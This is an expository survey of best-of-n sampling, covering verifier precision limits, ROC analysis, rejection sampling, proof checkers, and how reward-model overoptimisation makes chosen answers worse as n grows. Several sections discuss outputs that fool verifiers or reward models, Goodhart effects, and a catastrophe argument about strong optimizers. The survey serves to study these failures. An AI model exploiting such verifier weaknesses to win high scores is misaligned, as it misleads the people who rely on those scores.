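For a problem with a known p, an accepted answer is worth having only if the precision limit, a/s, is greater than c/(1 + c), which is 80% when c = 4. If the limit is above this threshold, more attempts always help. Otherwise, the best number of attempts is zero. An intermediate number can be best only because users choose n without knowing which problems are hard.

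In the mixture of easy and hard problems above, with c = 4, an accepted answer is worth 0.74 on average on the easy problems and −3.23 on the hard ones. The easy problems usually yield an accepted answer within a few attempts. The hard ones take longer, and the accepted answer is usually wrong. The average value per problem peaks at 0.08 with two attempts, is slightly negative at four, and approaches −1.25 as n grows.

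The measured curves have the same shape. Stroebl and colleagues found that HumanEval exercises do divide into easy and hard ones, with few in between. At c = 4, the best n was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, and when c was high enough, the best n was zero. The decline was much more gradual for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models than for Llama-3.1-70B, so the best n for those models was much higher at low values of c. The researchers could not explain the difference, and they say they have no evidence about which value of c applies to any real use.

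### Verifiers that give scores

Many verifiers give a score instead of a verdict, and the user can choose how high a score to require. Raising this threshold lowers both f and τ. Plotting τ against f for every threshold gives the ROC curve, a standard tool for describing tests and classifiers. It runs from the bottom left, where the verifier accepts nothing, to the top right, where it accepts everything. T(f) denotes the curve's height at f.

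Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that p and this curve completely determine the accuracy of best-of-n on a given problem. Take a wrong candidate that a fraction f of all wrong answers outscore. By the definition of the curve, a fraction T(f) of correct answers outscore it too. Another random candidate therefore scores lower with probability

ψ(f) = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − T(f))

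and all n − 1 others do so with probability ψ(f)^(n−1). Among wrong answers, f is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each of the n candidates is wrong with probability 1 − p, so averaging over f and adding up the n candidates gives the chance that a wrong one wins. Subtracting that from 1 gives

accuracy = 1 − n(1 − p) ∫₀¹ ψ(f)^(n−1) df

When n is large, the winner comes from the very top of the scores, so only the bottom-left corner of the curve matters. If the curve starts at zero with slope m, accuracy approaches

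mp / (mp + 1 − p)

This is the same precision limit, with the slope m in place of τ/f. If the curve starts above zero, some correct answers outscore every wrong one, and accuracy approaches 100%.

At n = 2, by contrast, accuracy depends on the area under the whole curve, which is the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. Two verifiers can have equal areas but very different slopes at the origin, so results at small n are a poor guide to accuracy at large n. Suppose that p is 0.1, verifier A accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, verifier B accepts 85% of correct answers and no wrong ones, and ties are broken at random. Both verifiers have an area of 0.925 and reach an accuracy of 17.65% at n = 2. At n = 5, A reaches 35% and B reaches 37%, a difference that only a large experiment would detect. At n = 100, A reaches 67% and B reaches nearly 100%.

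Dorner and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any verifier whose accuracy levels off below 100%, other verifiers can match its accuracy up to some n as closely as one likes, yet eventually reach 100% or fall to zero. We can rule out a fall if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it only gets flatter from left to right, but the eventual limit is still unknown. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, two Qwen3 models of different sizes scored answers from a third. Accuracy was the same with either verifier at small n but differed increasingly as n grew.

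### Drawing until an answer passes

We can draw candidates until one scores above a threshold and return that one, instead of fixing n. Dorner and colleagues call this rejection sampling, a term OpenAI lists as a synonym for best-of-n. Rejection sampling takes 1/s draws on average, and its accuracy is a/s however many draws it takes. With verifier A and p = 0.1, it averages 7.4 draws and is 67% accurate. Best-of-8 uses slightly more draws and reaches only 46%, because 31% of the time none of its eight candidates passes.

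Dorner and colleagues prove that drawing until an answer passes is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of draws, provided the ROC curve is concave. Drawing until an answer passes uses fewer draws when a good answer comes early, which leaves more for cases where none has come yet. As the average number of draws grows, the accuracy of both methods approaches the same limit. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the advantage over best-of-n also disappeared as the number of draws grew.

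The method's running time is unpredictable, its draws are hard to run in parallel, and someone has to choose the threshold. It also needs a cap for problems on which nothing passes, which Dorner and colleagues set at 25 draws. Even with a cap, stopping early saves money. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, which used measured solve and error rates, stopping at the first program to pass the public tests solved about as many problems as using the whole budget and cost 5% to 25% less.

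Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, analyse the same procedure. Their results imply that, when nothing restricts how selective the system can be, drawing until an answer passes improves on a single answer by

p(1 − p)(τ − f)/s

The gain is zero when τ equals f, because acceptance then carries no information. Developers may also want to limit how far the output moves from the model's usual distribution. If that limit is tight, always sampling until the verifier accepts an answer will exceed it, so the paper proposes a version that sometimes returns a rejected answer.

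### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Whether an accepted answer is a false accept depends on what the user wants. A pupil checking homework may need only the final number. For someone who wants a proof, or solutions to train another model on, a correct number reached by an invalid argument is a false accept.

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions whose final answers were correct. They found skipped steps, unjustified assumptions, arithmetic slips and misunderstood definitions. In one case, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct listed seven steps for solving a competition problem, carried out none of the calculations, and then gave the correct answer, 245.

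As more candidates were drawn, accuracy measured by final answer and accuracy measured by human reading both rose, but the gap between them remained. Flawed solutions were more common on harder problems, and they inflated coverage more than best-of-n accuracy. Part of the apparent room for improvement between best-of-n accuracy and coverage therefore consists of lucky or badly argued answers, which a verifier should not select.

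Answers marked correct are more likely to rest on invalid reasoning when the problems are harder. Brown and colleagues checked 105 correct answers to GSM8K problems by hand and found valid reasoning in 96 of them. On the problems that the model solved at most a tenth of the time, 11 of 15 were valid, and three of the other four were marked correct only because the answer key was wrong. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges with experience of mathematical olympiads graded over 5,000 proofs by language models. On competition problems, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar accuracy when only the final answer counted. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%.

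The judges were fairly reliable. Two of them agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that both graded, which implies an error rate of about 5% each if their mistakes were independent. Dekoninck and colleagues also had o4-mini choose among eight of its own proofs. Results stopped improving after about five candidates when it marked each proof as correct or incorrect, or scored it from 0 to 7, but kept improving up to eight when it compared proofs in pairs, as in a tournament.

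Checking each step of an answer is one remedy, but it takes a lot of computation and its benefits are still uncertain. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that rewrites an answer as a series of justified steps, has language models judge each one, and then either certifies the answer or declines. The tests used small open models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The original answers were right 56.3% of the time and the certified ones 87.6%, but the system certified an answer on only 35% of its attempts. A simpler method, which returned an answer only when enough of eight samples agreed, generated about as much output and was right 82.9% of the time when answering the same share of questions. The test included so few questions that the difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

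Gupta and colleagues then had other language models audit the certified arguments without the answer key. These auditors accepted only 61% to 68% of the arguments. The one auditor that read all 105 rejected 25 that had the right answer. Some of the rejections may be mistakes, because the auditors saw a shortened version of each argument and no person checked their decisions.

### Proof checkers

Formal proof checkers come closest to a verifier with an f of zero. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, people write both the theorem and its proof as code, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Stroebl and colleagues classify such checkers as oracle verifiers because a proof that passes is certain to be valid.

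When f is zero, the success formula becomes 1 − (1 − τp)^n, and the limit is 100% whenever τp is above zero, so even rare successes are useful. If a model produces a valid proof once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 95% chance that 30,000 attempts will yield at least one. The verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones would limit accuracy to 0.2% on the same problem.

Requiring proofs in Lean lowers p, because they are harder to write than proofs in English. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct English proofs for almost 83% of a sample of problems from PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems. The best specialised Lean model they considered solved under 19% of the benchmark, and a private multi-stage system solved 50%.

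The remaining risk is that the theorem stated in Lean is not the intended one. Gupta and colleagues, who suggest using Lean to test their own system, note that people would still have to compare the formal statements with the original problems. Small slips can change the meaning. For example, Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may mean something else. If a statement's assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them, and Lean will accept a short proof.

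The effect of a misstated theorem on best-of-n depends on whether the statement is fixed before sampling. If it is, a reader can check it carefully once for all n candidates, but if they miss a mistake, every accepted proof will be of the wrong theorem. If the model writes a new statement on each attempt, proofs of misstated theorems act like false accepts. For example, if 1% of attempts state the theorem faithfully and prove it, while another 1% misstate it and prove the misstated version, the precision limit is 50% even though the checker made no errors.

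## Why more candidates can make the chosen one worse

Normally distributed noise in a judge's scores slows the gain from extra candidates, and false accepts cap it. With some judges, though, accuracy rises and then falls as n grows.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) reported an early example of this effect in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They had a language model write 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 grade-school problems, labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer, and trained a model with 6 billion parameters to estimate the chance that a solution was correct. When they used this model to choose the top-scored solution to each new problem, accuracy rose with the number of solutions up to 400 per problem, then fell. They explained that a larger search eventually turns up "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". In most of their tests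 they used 100 solutions per problem, which gave most of the benefit.

### The best right answer against the best wrong one

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) explain such declines as a competition between the highest-scored right answer and the highest-scored wrong one. Best-of-n returns a right answer only if the right one scores higher. If each candidate has probability p of being right, n candidates include about np right answers and n(1 − p) wrong ones. Both top scores rise as n grows, and the upper tails of the two score distributions determine which rises faster.

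The first step, from one candidate to two, depends instead on A, the area under the ROC curve. Accuracy rises at that step exactly when A is above ½, meaning that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more often than not. A judge can pass that test and still lose at the top of the scores, which leaves four typical patterns:

| | Right answers have the stronger upper tail | Wrong answers have the stronger upper tail |
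|---|---|---|
| A above ½ | Accuracy rises towards 100% | Accuracy rises, then falls towards zero |
| A below ½ | Accuracy falls, then rises towards 100% | Accuracy falls towards zero |

Suppose the scores of right answers are normally distributed with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and those of wrong answers with mean μw and standard deviation σw. Then A is above ½ when μc is greater than μw. But the highest of n draws lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean, so when n is large enough, the top score almost always comes from the group with the larger standard deviation, whatever the means. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy therefore rises and then falls as n grows. In this case the ROC curve starts with a slope of zero, so the precision limit is also zero.

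Even when the chance of choosing a right answer approaches 1 as n grows, it may do so slowly. The failure rate on a problem shrinks exponentially in n with a perfect judge, but only roughly as a power of n, at best, when the judge's scores are normally distributed. If right and wrong answers have the same mean score and the standard deviation is 10% larger for right answers, generating ten times as many candidates removes less than 40% of the failures.

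### When the decline begins

Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point by setting the two top scores equal:

μc + σc√(2 ln n) = μw + σw√(2 ln n)

Solving for n gives

n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) )

If the means differ by 1, n* is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5, about 260 when they differ by 0.3, and about 270,000 when they differ by 0.2. A small error in measuring the standard deviations can therefore change n* by orders of magnitude.

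The formula is also only approximate. Yano and colleagues describe n* as a crossover scale and not the exact optimum, although it agreed well with the peaks in their simulations. It can be a long way off. Take a mean gap of 1, a σc of 1 and a σw of 1.3, and let half of all candidates be right. Calculating accuracy directly, without the approximation for the top scores, gives:

| n | 1 | 15 | 260 | 3,500 |
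|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 71% | 64% | about 50% |

The peak comes at about 15 candidates, not 260. With a σw of 1.5, it comes at about 5, close to the formula's 7.

The peak is easier to understand if we ask how likely an answer is to be right, given its score. In the example with a σw of 1.3, that chance is highest at a score of 2.45, where it is 73%. It falls at higher scores, where wrong answers make up a growing share. The best of 15 candidates typically scores about 2.5, while the best of 260 typically scores about 3.7, where only 66% of answers are right.

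### Scores from real reward models

To test whether real scores behave like this, Yano and colleagues used six reward models that rank near the top of RewardBench 2 to score answers that Brown and colleagues had sampled for mathematics and coding problems. There were 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a model answering it. Across the six reward models and three sets of answers, right answers had the higher average score in all 18 cases, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Of the individual problems, 71% met the normal model's conditions for a rise followed by a fall.

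Average accuracy nevertheless kept rising up to 8,192 candidates, the largest number tested, for all four reward models with full results. With the smallest of them, average accuracy rose from 32.6% at 32 candidates to 37.3% at 8,192, even though it fell from 15.8% to 3.7% on the problems where accuracy reversed.

The figure of 71% probably overstates how often a decline matters in practice. On many problems, the turning point may lie beyond the number of candidates people would draw. The variance also covers the whole distribution of scores, while best-of-n uses only the top. In most of the cases with answers from a Llama model, the scores of wrong answers had a longer tail below the average than above it, so some of their extra variance came from answers with very low scores, which best-of-n never picks. The normal curve also often fits the scores poorly. For one reward model, a standard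 test accepted it for the right answers on 41% of problems and for the wrong answers on only 9%.

### Stopping without knowing which answers are right

The formula for n* uses the average and spread of the scores for right and wrong answers separately, which are unknown when the system is in use. Yano and colleagues estimate them from the scores alone. After each new candidate, they fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores so far and assume the one with the higher mean represents the right answers. If the distribution with the lower mean has the larger spread and the estimated n* is no greater than the number of candidates already drawn, they stop and return the top-scored answer. They never stop before 32 candidates, because the approximation is poor for small n.

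With three reward models from the Skywork series and a budget of 8,192 candidates, this rule kept overall accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of ordinary best-of-n and used 21% to 28% fewer samples. With a reward model released alongside RewardBench 2, it used 32% fewer samples and raised accuracy from 34.3% to 35.0%. On the problems where accuracy reversed with that reward model, the rule only partly prevented the decline. Accuracy on those problems fell from 19% at 32 candidates to 5.7% at 8,192 without the rule and 11.6% with it.

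The rule fails when wrong answers have the higher average score and the smaller spread. The fit then labels the wrong answers as the right ones, and sampling stops when more candidates would have helped. This could happen on 1.4% of problems. Requiring the two means to differ by at least one point reduces that share to 0.4%, but also reduces the share of problems on which the rule can help from 71% to 57%. The rule also works only if the scores fall into two groups, one for right answers and one for wrong answers, so it doesn't apply to letters or summaries.

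### Heavy-tailed errors

When answer quality lies on a continuous scale, independent noise can also undo the gain if the noise is heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, which makes extreme values much more common than under a normal curve.

Suppose that a judge scores letters perfectly, except that it misreads one letter in a hundred and gives it an enormous random score unrelated to its quality. If any of the n letters is misread, a misread letter wins, and its quality is average. Otherwise the best letter wins. The average gain is therefore 0.99^n × e(n), in units of σ:

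| n | 1 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 0 | 1.39 | 1.53 | 0.92 | 0.00 |

This invented judge ranks 99% of random pairs correctly, yet the letter it chooses from 1,000 is no better than one picked at random. Under joint normality, the same accuracy would imply a ρ of 0.9995 and nearly the full gain of 3.24σ at n = 1,000. The judge's error affects only one letter in a hundred, so it barely lowers accuracy on pairs, but a set of 1,000 candidates almost certainly includes an affected letter.

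Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the score as true quality plus an independent error. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense) and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of candidates scoring above a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. This happens because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error. Far out in a heavy tail, an error of 1,000 is hardly less likely than one of 999, so a letter one point better is barely more likely to reach the threshold.

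Suppose instead that the tail of the error thins out faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average quality above the threshold then grows without limit, provided quality itself has no upper limit. Their proof extends the earlier result for normal noise to many other light-tailed errors.

An exponential error is the borderline case. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if quality is uniformly distributed over a fixed range and the error is exponential, the benefit of selection reaches a plateau. For example, suppose quality is uniform from 0 to 10 and the error averages 2.5 points. Letters that score above 10 then have an average quality of 7.7, whether they score 11 or 20. Each extra point of score makes the required error less likely by the same factor for every letter, so the relative chances of good and bad letters stay the same, and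 selecting harder neither raises nor lowers the average quality.

When errors follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. With a ρ of 0.99, it is unsafe to be more selective than the top 14% of candidates, which corresponds to best-of-7.

### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They used one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also used both models to score strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The smaller model's scores looked normal, but Starling's were ambiguous.

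Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched directly for strings that Starling would score highly. The best string they found scored about two points above the average for the Llama model's texts, and the Llama model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Returning that string 1% of the time would move the output by 13.35 nats, as far as best-of-n with about 1.7 million candidates, but would raise the average score by less than 0.03 points.

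This is fairly good evidence about best-of-n, which can only pick from what the model writes. A tail that doesn't show up in 16,000 samples will rarely affect a best-of-100. But the tests covered only two reward models, both from 2024 or earlier, and measured scores rather than errors. Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors, because otherwise two heavy tails would have to cancel out.

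If these reward models are typical, reward model errors are usually light-tailed. Light-tailed errors should never cause a reversal if they are independent, yet Gao and colleagues observed one. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent in practice.

### When the error depends on quality

Light-tailed errors can cause a reversal if they are larger for some candidates than for others. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The judge scores very good and very bad letters exactly, but adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of letters within one standard deviation of the average. The judge is right on average at every level of quality.

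With quality and scores measured from the average, the expected quality of a letter is 0.9 if it scores 2 but only 0.45 if it scores 3. Ordinary judging errors can give middling letters a score of 3, and letters that deserve a 3 are very rare. Kwa and colleagues state that expected quality goes to zero as the score grows. A direct calculation gives a limit of 1, because letters at the top of the middling range need the smallest error to reach a given score. Their main point still holds, since the quality of the chosen letter stops growing even though the errors are unbiased and have thin tails.

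Dependence between quality and the judge's error does not by itself cause a reversal. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) let quality and error be jointly normal with any correlation. As long as quality varies more than the error does, selecting for high scores keeps raising quality. The gain formula ρ × σ × e(n) already implies this, because it requires score and quality to be jointly normal but doesn't require the error to be independent of quality. Under joint normality, more candidates lower expected quality only if ρ is negative.

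Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which selection drives quality to its minimum. Quality is never negative, worse candidates tend to have larger errors, and the errors overall have a heavy tail, so high scores belong to terrible candidates. A lighter tail makes quality fall faster as the score threshold rises, but it also makes a given threshold harder to reach. When selection is equally strict, the difference between tails disappears in the limit, and the top 1/n of candidates by score have about 1/n of the average quality, whatever the exact shape of the tail.

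A real judge could come close to this case if whatever makes an answer bad also raises its score. A rater might prefer an answer that confidently cites an invented source to one that acknowledges a gap. Kwa and colleagues similarly suggest that the features that cause large reward-model errors may be undesirable in themselves, but they add that nobody yet understands why such answers have low quality.

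### Judges with a maximum score

The theorems about heavy tails assume that scores have no upper limit, but many judges score out of ten or output a probability. Even a reward model whose output has no set range has a highest possible score, because it accepts only finitely many texts as input. Kwa and colleagues therefore treat a distribution as heavy-tailed in practice if a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over the range it covers.

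Squeezing the scores into a fixed range can prevent the worst outcome in reinforcement learning. It does not protect best-of-n, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged. The result of best-of-n depends on how true quality changes towards the top of the ranking, which cannot be worked out from the shape of the score distribution alone.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, redefine heavy and light tails for scores between 0 and 1. They call a tail heavy if many candidates score close to 1, and light if very few do. Their analysis favours picking the top score when tails are light and choosing more cautiously when they are heavy, so they estimate the tail separately for each prompt. By their definition, a judge who gives nearly every letter full marks has a heavy tail, even though none of the scores is extreme in the usual sense. Results about one kind of heavy tail therefore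 do not carry over to the other.

### Searching a very large space

Best-of-n can only choose from answers that the model already writes. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a much stronger optimizer that knows its environment fully and takes whatever actions lead to the highest-scored outcome. They assume that most possible outcomes are bad, but that a system acting at random does little harm because it lacks the skill to bring about the bad ones.

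How much information about what people want must the score then contain to keep the result safe? The simplest version of their model has only safe and unsafe outcomes, and each outcome is attainable with probability q. Nobody knows which ones are attainable when the score is designed. If a fraction b of outcomes is safe and the system must reach a safe one with probability v, they prove that

information ≥ (1/q) × D

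where D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that lands heads with probability b. Suppose that one outcome in a million is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the system must succeed half the time. D is then about 9 bits, and the score must contain at least 9 million bits of information, or about a megabyte. Identifying one safe outcome isn't enough, because it will probably be unattainable. The score has to put a safe outcome on top in about a million different situations.

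A megabyte is not much, so how much the result matters in practice depends on the numbers. Marklund and colleagues suggest, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that describing one outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes and that a safe score might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

The proof also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Real reward models are useful because they generalise from their training examples. An extended version of the theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups, which is still a strong restriction. Both versions assume that what people want is independent of what is attainable, which may not hold because people have already arranged the world to suit themselves.

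The same paper also proves that limited optimization can help. However little information the score is allowed to contain, there is some score that, when optimized by some limited amount, does better than the best policy chosen without any information. The proof doesn't show what that amount is for a given judge.

Best-of-n is a limited optimizer because it can make any particular answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample. If a model writes a certain disastrous answer once in a billion tries, choosing from 1,000 candidates will produce that answer at most once in a million, however highly the judge scores it.

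## How reward model size and training data move the peak

To find where true quality peaks, researchers have to measure the quality of the winning answer at many values of n and on many prompts. Most can't afford that many human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as true quality and used smaller reward models, trained on its choices, as judges. Because they didn't have to pay for human ratings, they could test a judge up to n = 60,000.

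### A gold model and its imitators

The large model, called the gold reward model, had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. A version of GPT-3 with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the answers. In each of 100,000 pairs, the researchers labeled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels contained no noise. The judges had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and were trained on 90,000 of these comparisons. The researchers dropped two even smaller judges that did barely better than chance.

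The paper's appendix follows a single prompt, a riddle about something that is full of holes but still holds water. The judge has 12 million parameters.

| n | Subject of the winning answer | Judge's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

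With ten candidates, the system answers the riddle correctly. With a hundred, it returns a sentence about a tornado that the judge scores far higher. Results on individual prompts are often this erratic, but the average over many prompts rises smoothly and then falls as the number of candidates grows.

### Where the curve peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the average gain in gold score over a single answer. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that

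R = d(α − βd)

Here α is the slope at the start, and β sets how quickly the slope declines. At distance d the slope is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at

d = α/(2β)

Putting this value back into the formula gives the height of the peak:

R = α²/(4β)

The score peaks at d = α/(2β), although a caption in the paper gives this value as the maximum score itself. The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance of the peak and four times the KL divergence.

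In an invented example where α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 candidates, with a gain of 1.25. Lowering β to 0.15 raises the gain at the peak by a third, to 1.67, but reaching it takes about 180,000 candidates. A modest improvement in the judge can therefore move the peak beyond any n that people would use in practice. The curve is very flat near the top. With β at 0.2, 90 candidates give 94% of the gain that 1,400 do.

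Gao and colleagues chose the formula by trying different ones on data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. Those predictions are stronger evidence for the formula than its fit to the data used to choose it, although the formula still has no derivation.

This partly matches the theory of noisy judges. Under joint normality, the gain is ρ × σ × e(n), and e(n) is about 1.3 times d for any n from 2 to 10,000. Random noise alone would therefore give a nearly straight line with a slope of about 1.3ρσ and a β of zero. Gao and colleagues accordingly link α to regressional Goodhart and attribute β mainly to answers unlike those the judge learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the judge may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

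### Larger judges, more comparisons and larger writers

Both coefficients change smoothly with the size of the judge, each by roughly the same amount for every tenfold increase in parameters. β falls as the judge grows, which makes the peak higher and moves it to a larger n. A larger judge should also have a steeper initial slope if it ranks answers more accurately, because the slope is proportional to ρ. This pattern can't continue forever, because if β fell below zero, the gain would eventually exceed σ√(2·KL), the most that any judge can achieve when quality is normally distributed.

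The amount of training data had a less regular effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better at predicting the gold model's choices than pure guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, and four passes lowered it only to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 lowered it to 0.655. Above the 2,000-comparison threshold, every judge improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. The larger judges did not reach the threshold with much less data, but this contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so it may be peculiar to the setup.

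Gao and colleagues suspected that two judges with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to best-of-n selection, whether that loss came from a large model or a lot of training data. They found weak evidence for this at n = 1,000.

A larger writer, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, produced better answers to begin with and gained less from selection. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both writers, and the gap between the judge's score and the gold score was also almost the same, even though a more capable writer might be expected to find more answers that fool the judge. This is less surprising for best-of-n, because n determines the strength of selection regardless of which model writes the candidates. Two model sizes are also too few to establish a trend.

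### A cap set by the amount of data

Aouad and colleagues offer the formula for data that was missing from the earlier work. If the judge learns from M comparisons and selection may move the output by at most K nats, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities limits the gain, so increasing K doesn't help when there are few comparisons, and collecting more comparisons doesn't help when K is small.

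The theory behind the formula imagines a large stock of possible answers whose qualities are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The system sees M comparisons between answers, and whoever chose the pairs knew nothing about quality or about which prompt would come up. It then picks a relevant answer. Aouad and colleagues prove that

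gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The limit from K uses a standard inequality from information theory. Let L be the chosen answer's quality minus the average quality. For any positive t, the inequality says that

t × (average of L after selection) ≤ K + ln(average of exp(tL) before selection)

Before selection, the choice of answer is independent of quality, so L is normal and the average on the right is exp(t²σ²/2). Dividing by t shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

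M limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data carry no information about any other answer, so picking one of the others gains nothing on average. About 2pM of the compared answers are relevant, so the gain can't exceed the average lead of the best of these. The argument that showed e(n) ≤ √(2 ln n) now gives an upper bound of σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). The extra 1 accounts for the option of picking an average answer when none of the relevant ones is better.

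A simple scheme comes close to the cap. It compares every pair among about √(2M) answers once, which uses all M comparisons and gives the full ranking, then picks the highest-ranked relevant answer. When M and K are large and K is not the tighter limit, the gain is about σ√(2 ln(p√(2M))). This is at most about 30% below the cap, because the logarithm of √(2M) is half that of 2M. With noisy comparisons, ranking the answers by how often they win works almost as well once M is large.

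The counting argument relies on the strong assumption that comparing two answers reveals nothing about a third. Marklund and colleagues assumed something similar about outcomes. Real reward models do generalise, so the proof doesn't rule out that they could beat the cap. Experiments are needed to show whether the formula describes them.

### From 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as the judges. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from users of a public chatbot comparison site. These answers formed 300 pairs per prompt, and the gold model's scores determined which answer in each pair was preferred. Training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. To test each judge, the researchers generated 8,192 answers to each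 of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

They then fitted curves of the form a + b × f(M) to ten judges in each setting. For the smallest model size, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, √M explained 80.3%, and M itself 57.1%, which rules out anything like steady growth with M. But ln M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test found no difference between it and √ln M. The two fit about equally well because they are almost linearly related over this range of M, where √ln M runs from 2.5 to 3.6 and ln M from 6.4 to 12.6.

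Training on noisy labels didn't settle whether ln M or √ln M fits better. The researchers drew each label at random, with odds that depended on the difference in gold score, which changed about a third of the labels. With these noisy labels, ln M fitted slightly better for the smallest judges, explaining 95.4% of the variation against 95.1% for √ln M. With exact labels and the two larger model sizes, √ln M had a small but statistically significant advantage.

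The researchers enlarged the training set by adding prompts and kept the number of comparisons per prompt at 300, so the smallest set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the benefit of larger sets may come from the greater variety of prompts, in which case adding comparisons on the same few prompts would help less than the curve suggests.

### What slow growth means in practice

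If the gain were exactly proportional to √ln M, doubling it would require raising M to the fourth power, so a team with 10,000 comparisons would need 10^16. If it were proportional to ln M, squaring M would be enough, and the team would need 10^8. The experiments can't distinguish well between these two formulas, though they imply very different data requirements.

The fitted curves also include the constant a, so the fourth-power rule doesn't apply to them directly. Suppose, for illustration, that a fitted √ln M curve crosses zero gain at 100 comparisons. Doubling the gain reached with 600 comparisons would then take about 4,800 in total, and doubling the gain reached with 300,000 would take about 46 billion. Adding comparisons would therefore help much more when the dataset is small.

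The theory also implies that n should grow with the data. Aouad and colleagues recommend a K that rises in step with ln(pM). Since K is roughly ln n − 1, n should then rise in proportion to M, so ten times as many comparisons would justify ten times as many candidates. Their near-optimal scheme exhausts its data at a smaller n, which grows only as √M, so the theory leaves the growth rate somewhere between √M and M. It also doesn't give the right n for any particular judge, because nobody knows p. The published fits describe the height of the peak, not the n at which it occurs, so this advice rests more on theory than on measurement.

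### Do newer judges still improve with size?

Larger judges and more training data seem to improve some kinds of judgement but not others. *WorldPM* (2025) trained judges with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million preferences from public forums. The judges got steadily better at spotting deceptive features in an answer as size and data increased, but their agreement with the subjective preferences of small groups of people, or of AI systems, showed no such trend. If deceptively attractive answers cause the decline after the peak, larger judges should move the peak to a larger n, even on tasks where their average agreement with users hardly changes.

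The type of judge may also matter. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that, on recent benchmarks, reward models that only output a score barely improved even at 70 billion parameters, while generative reward models, which write out their judgement as text, improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion parameters.

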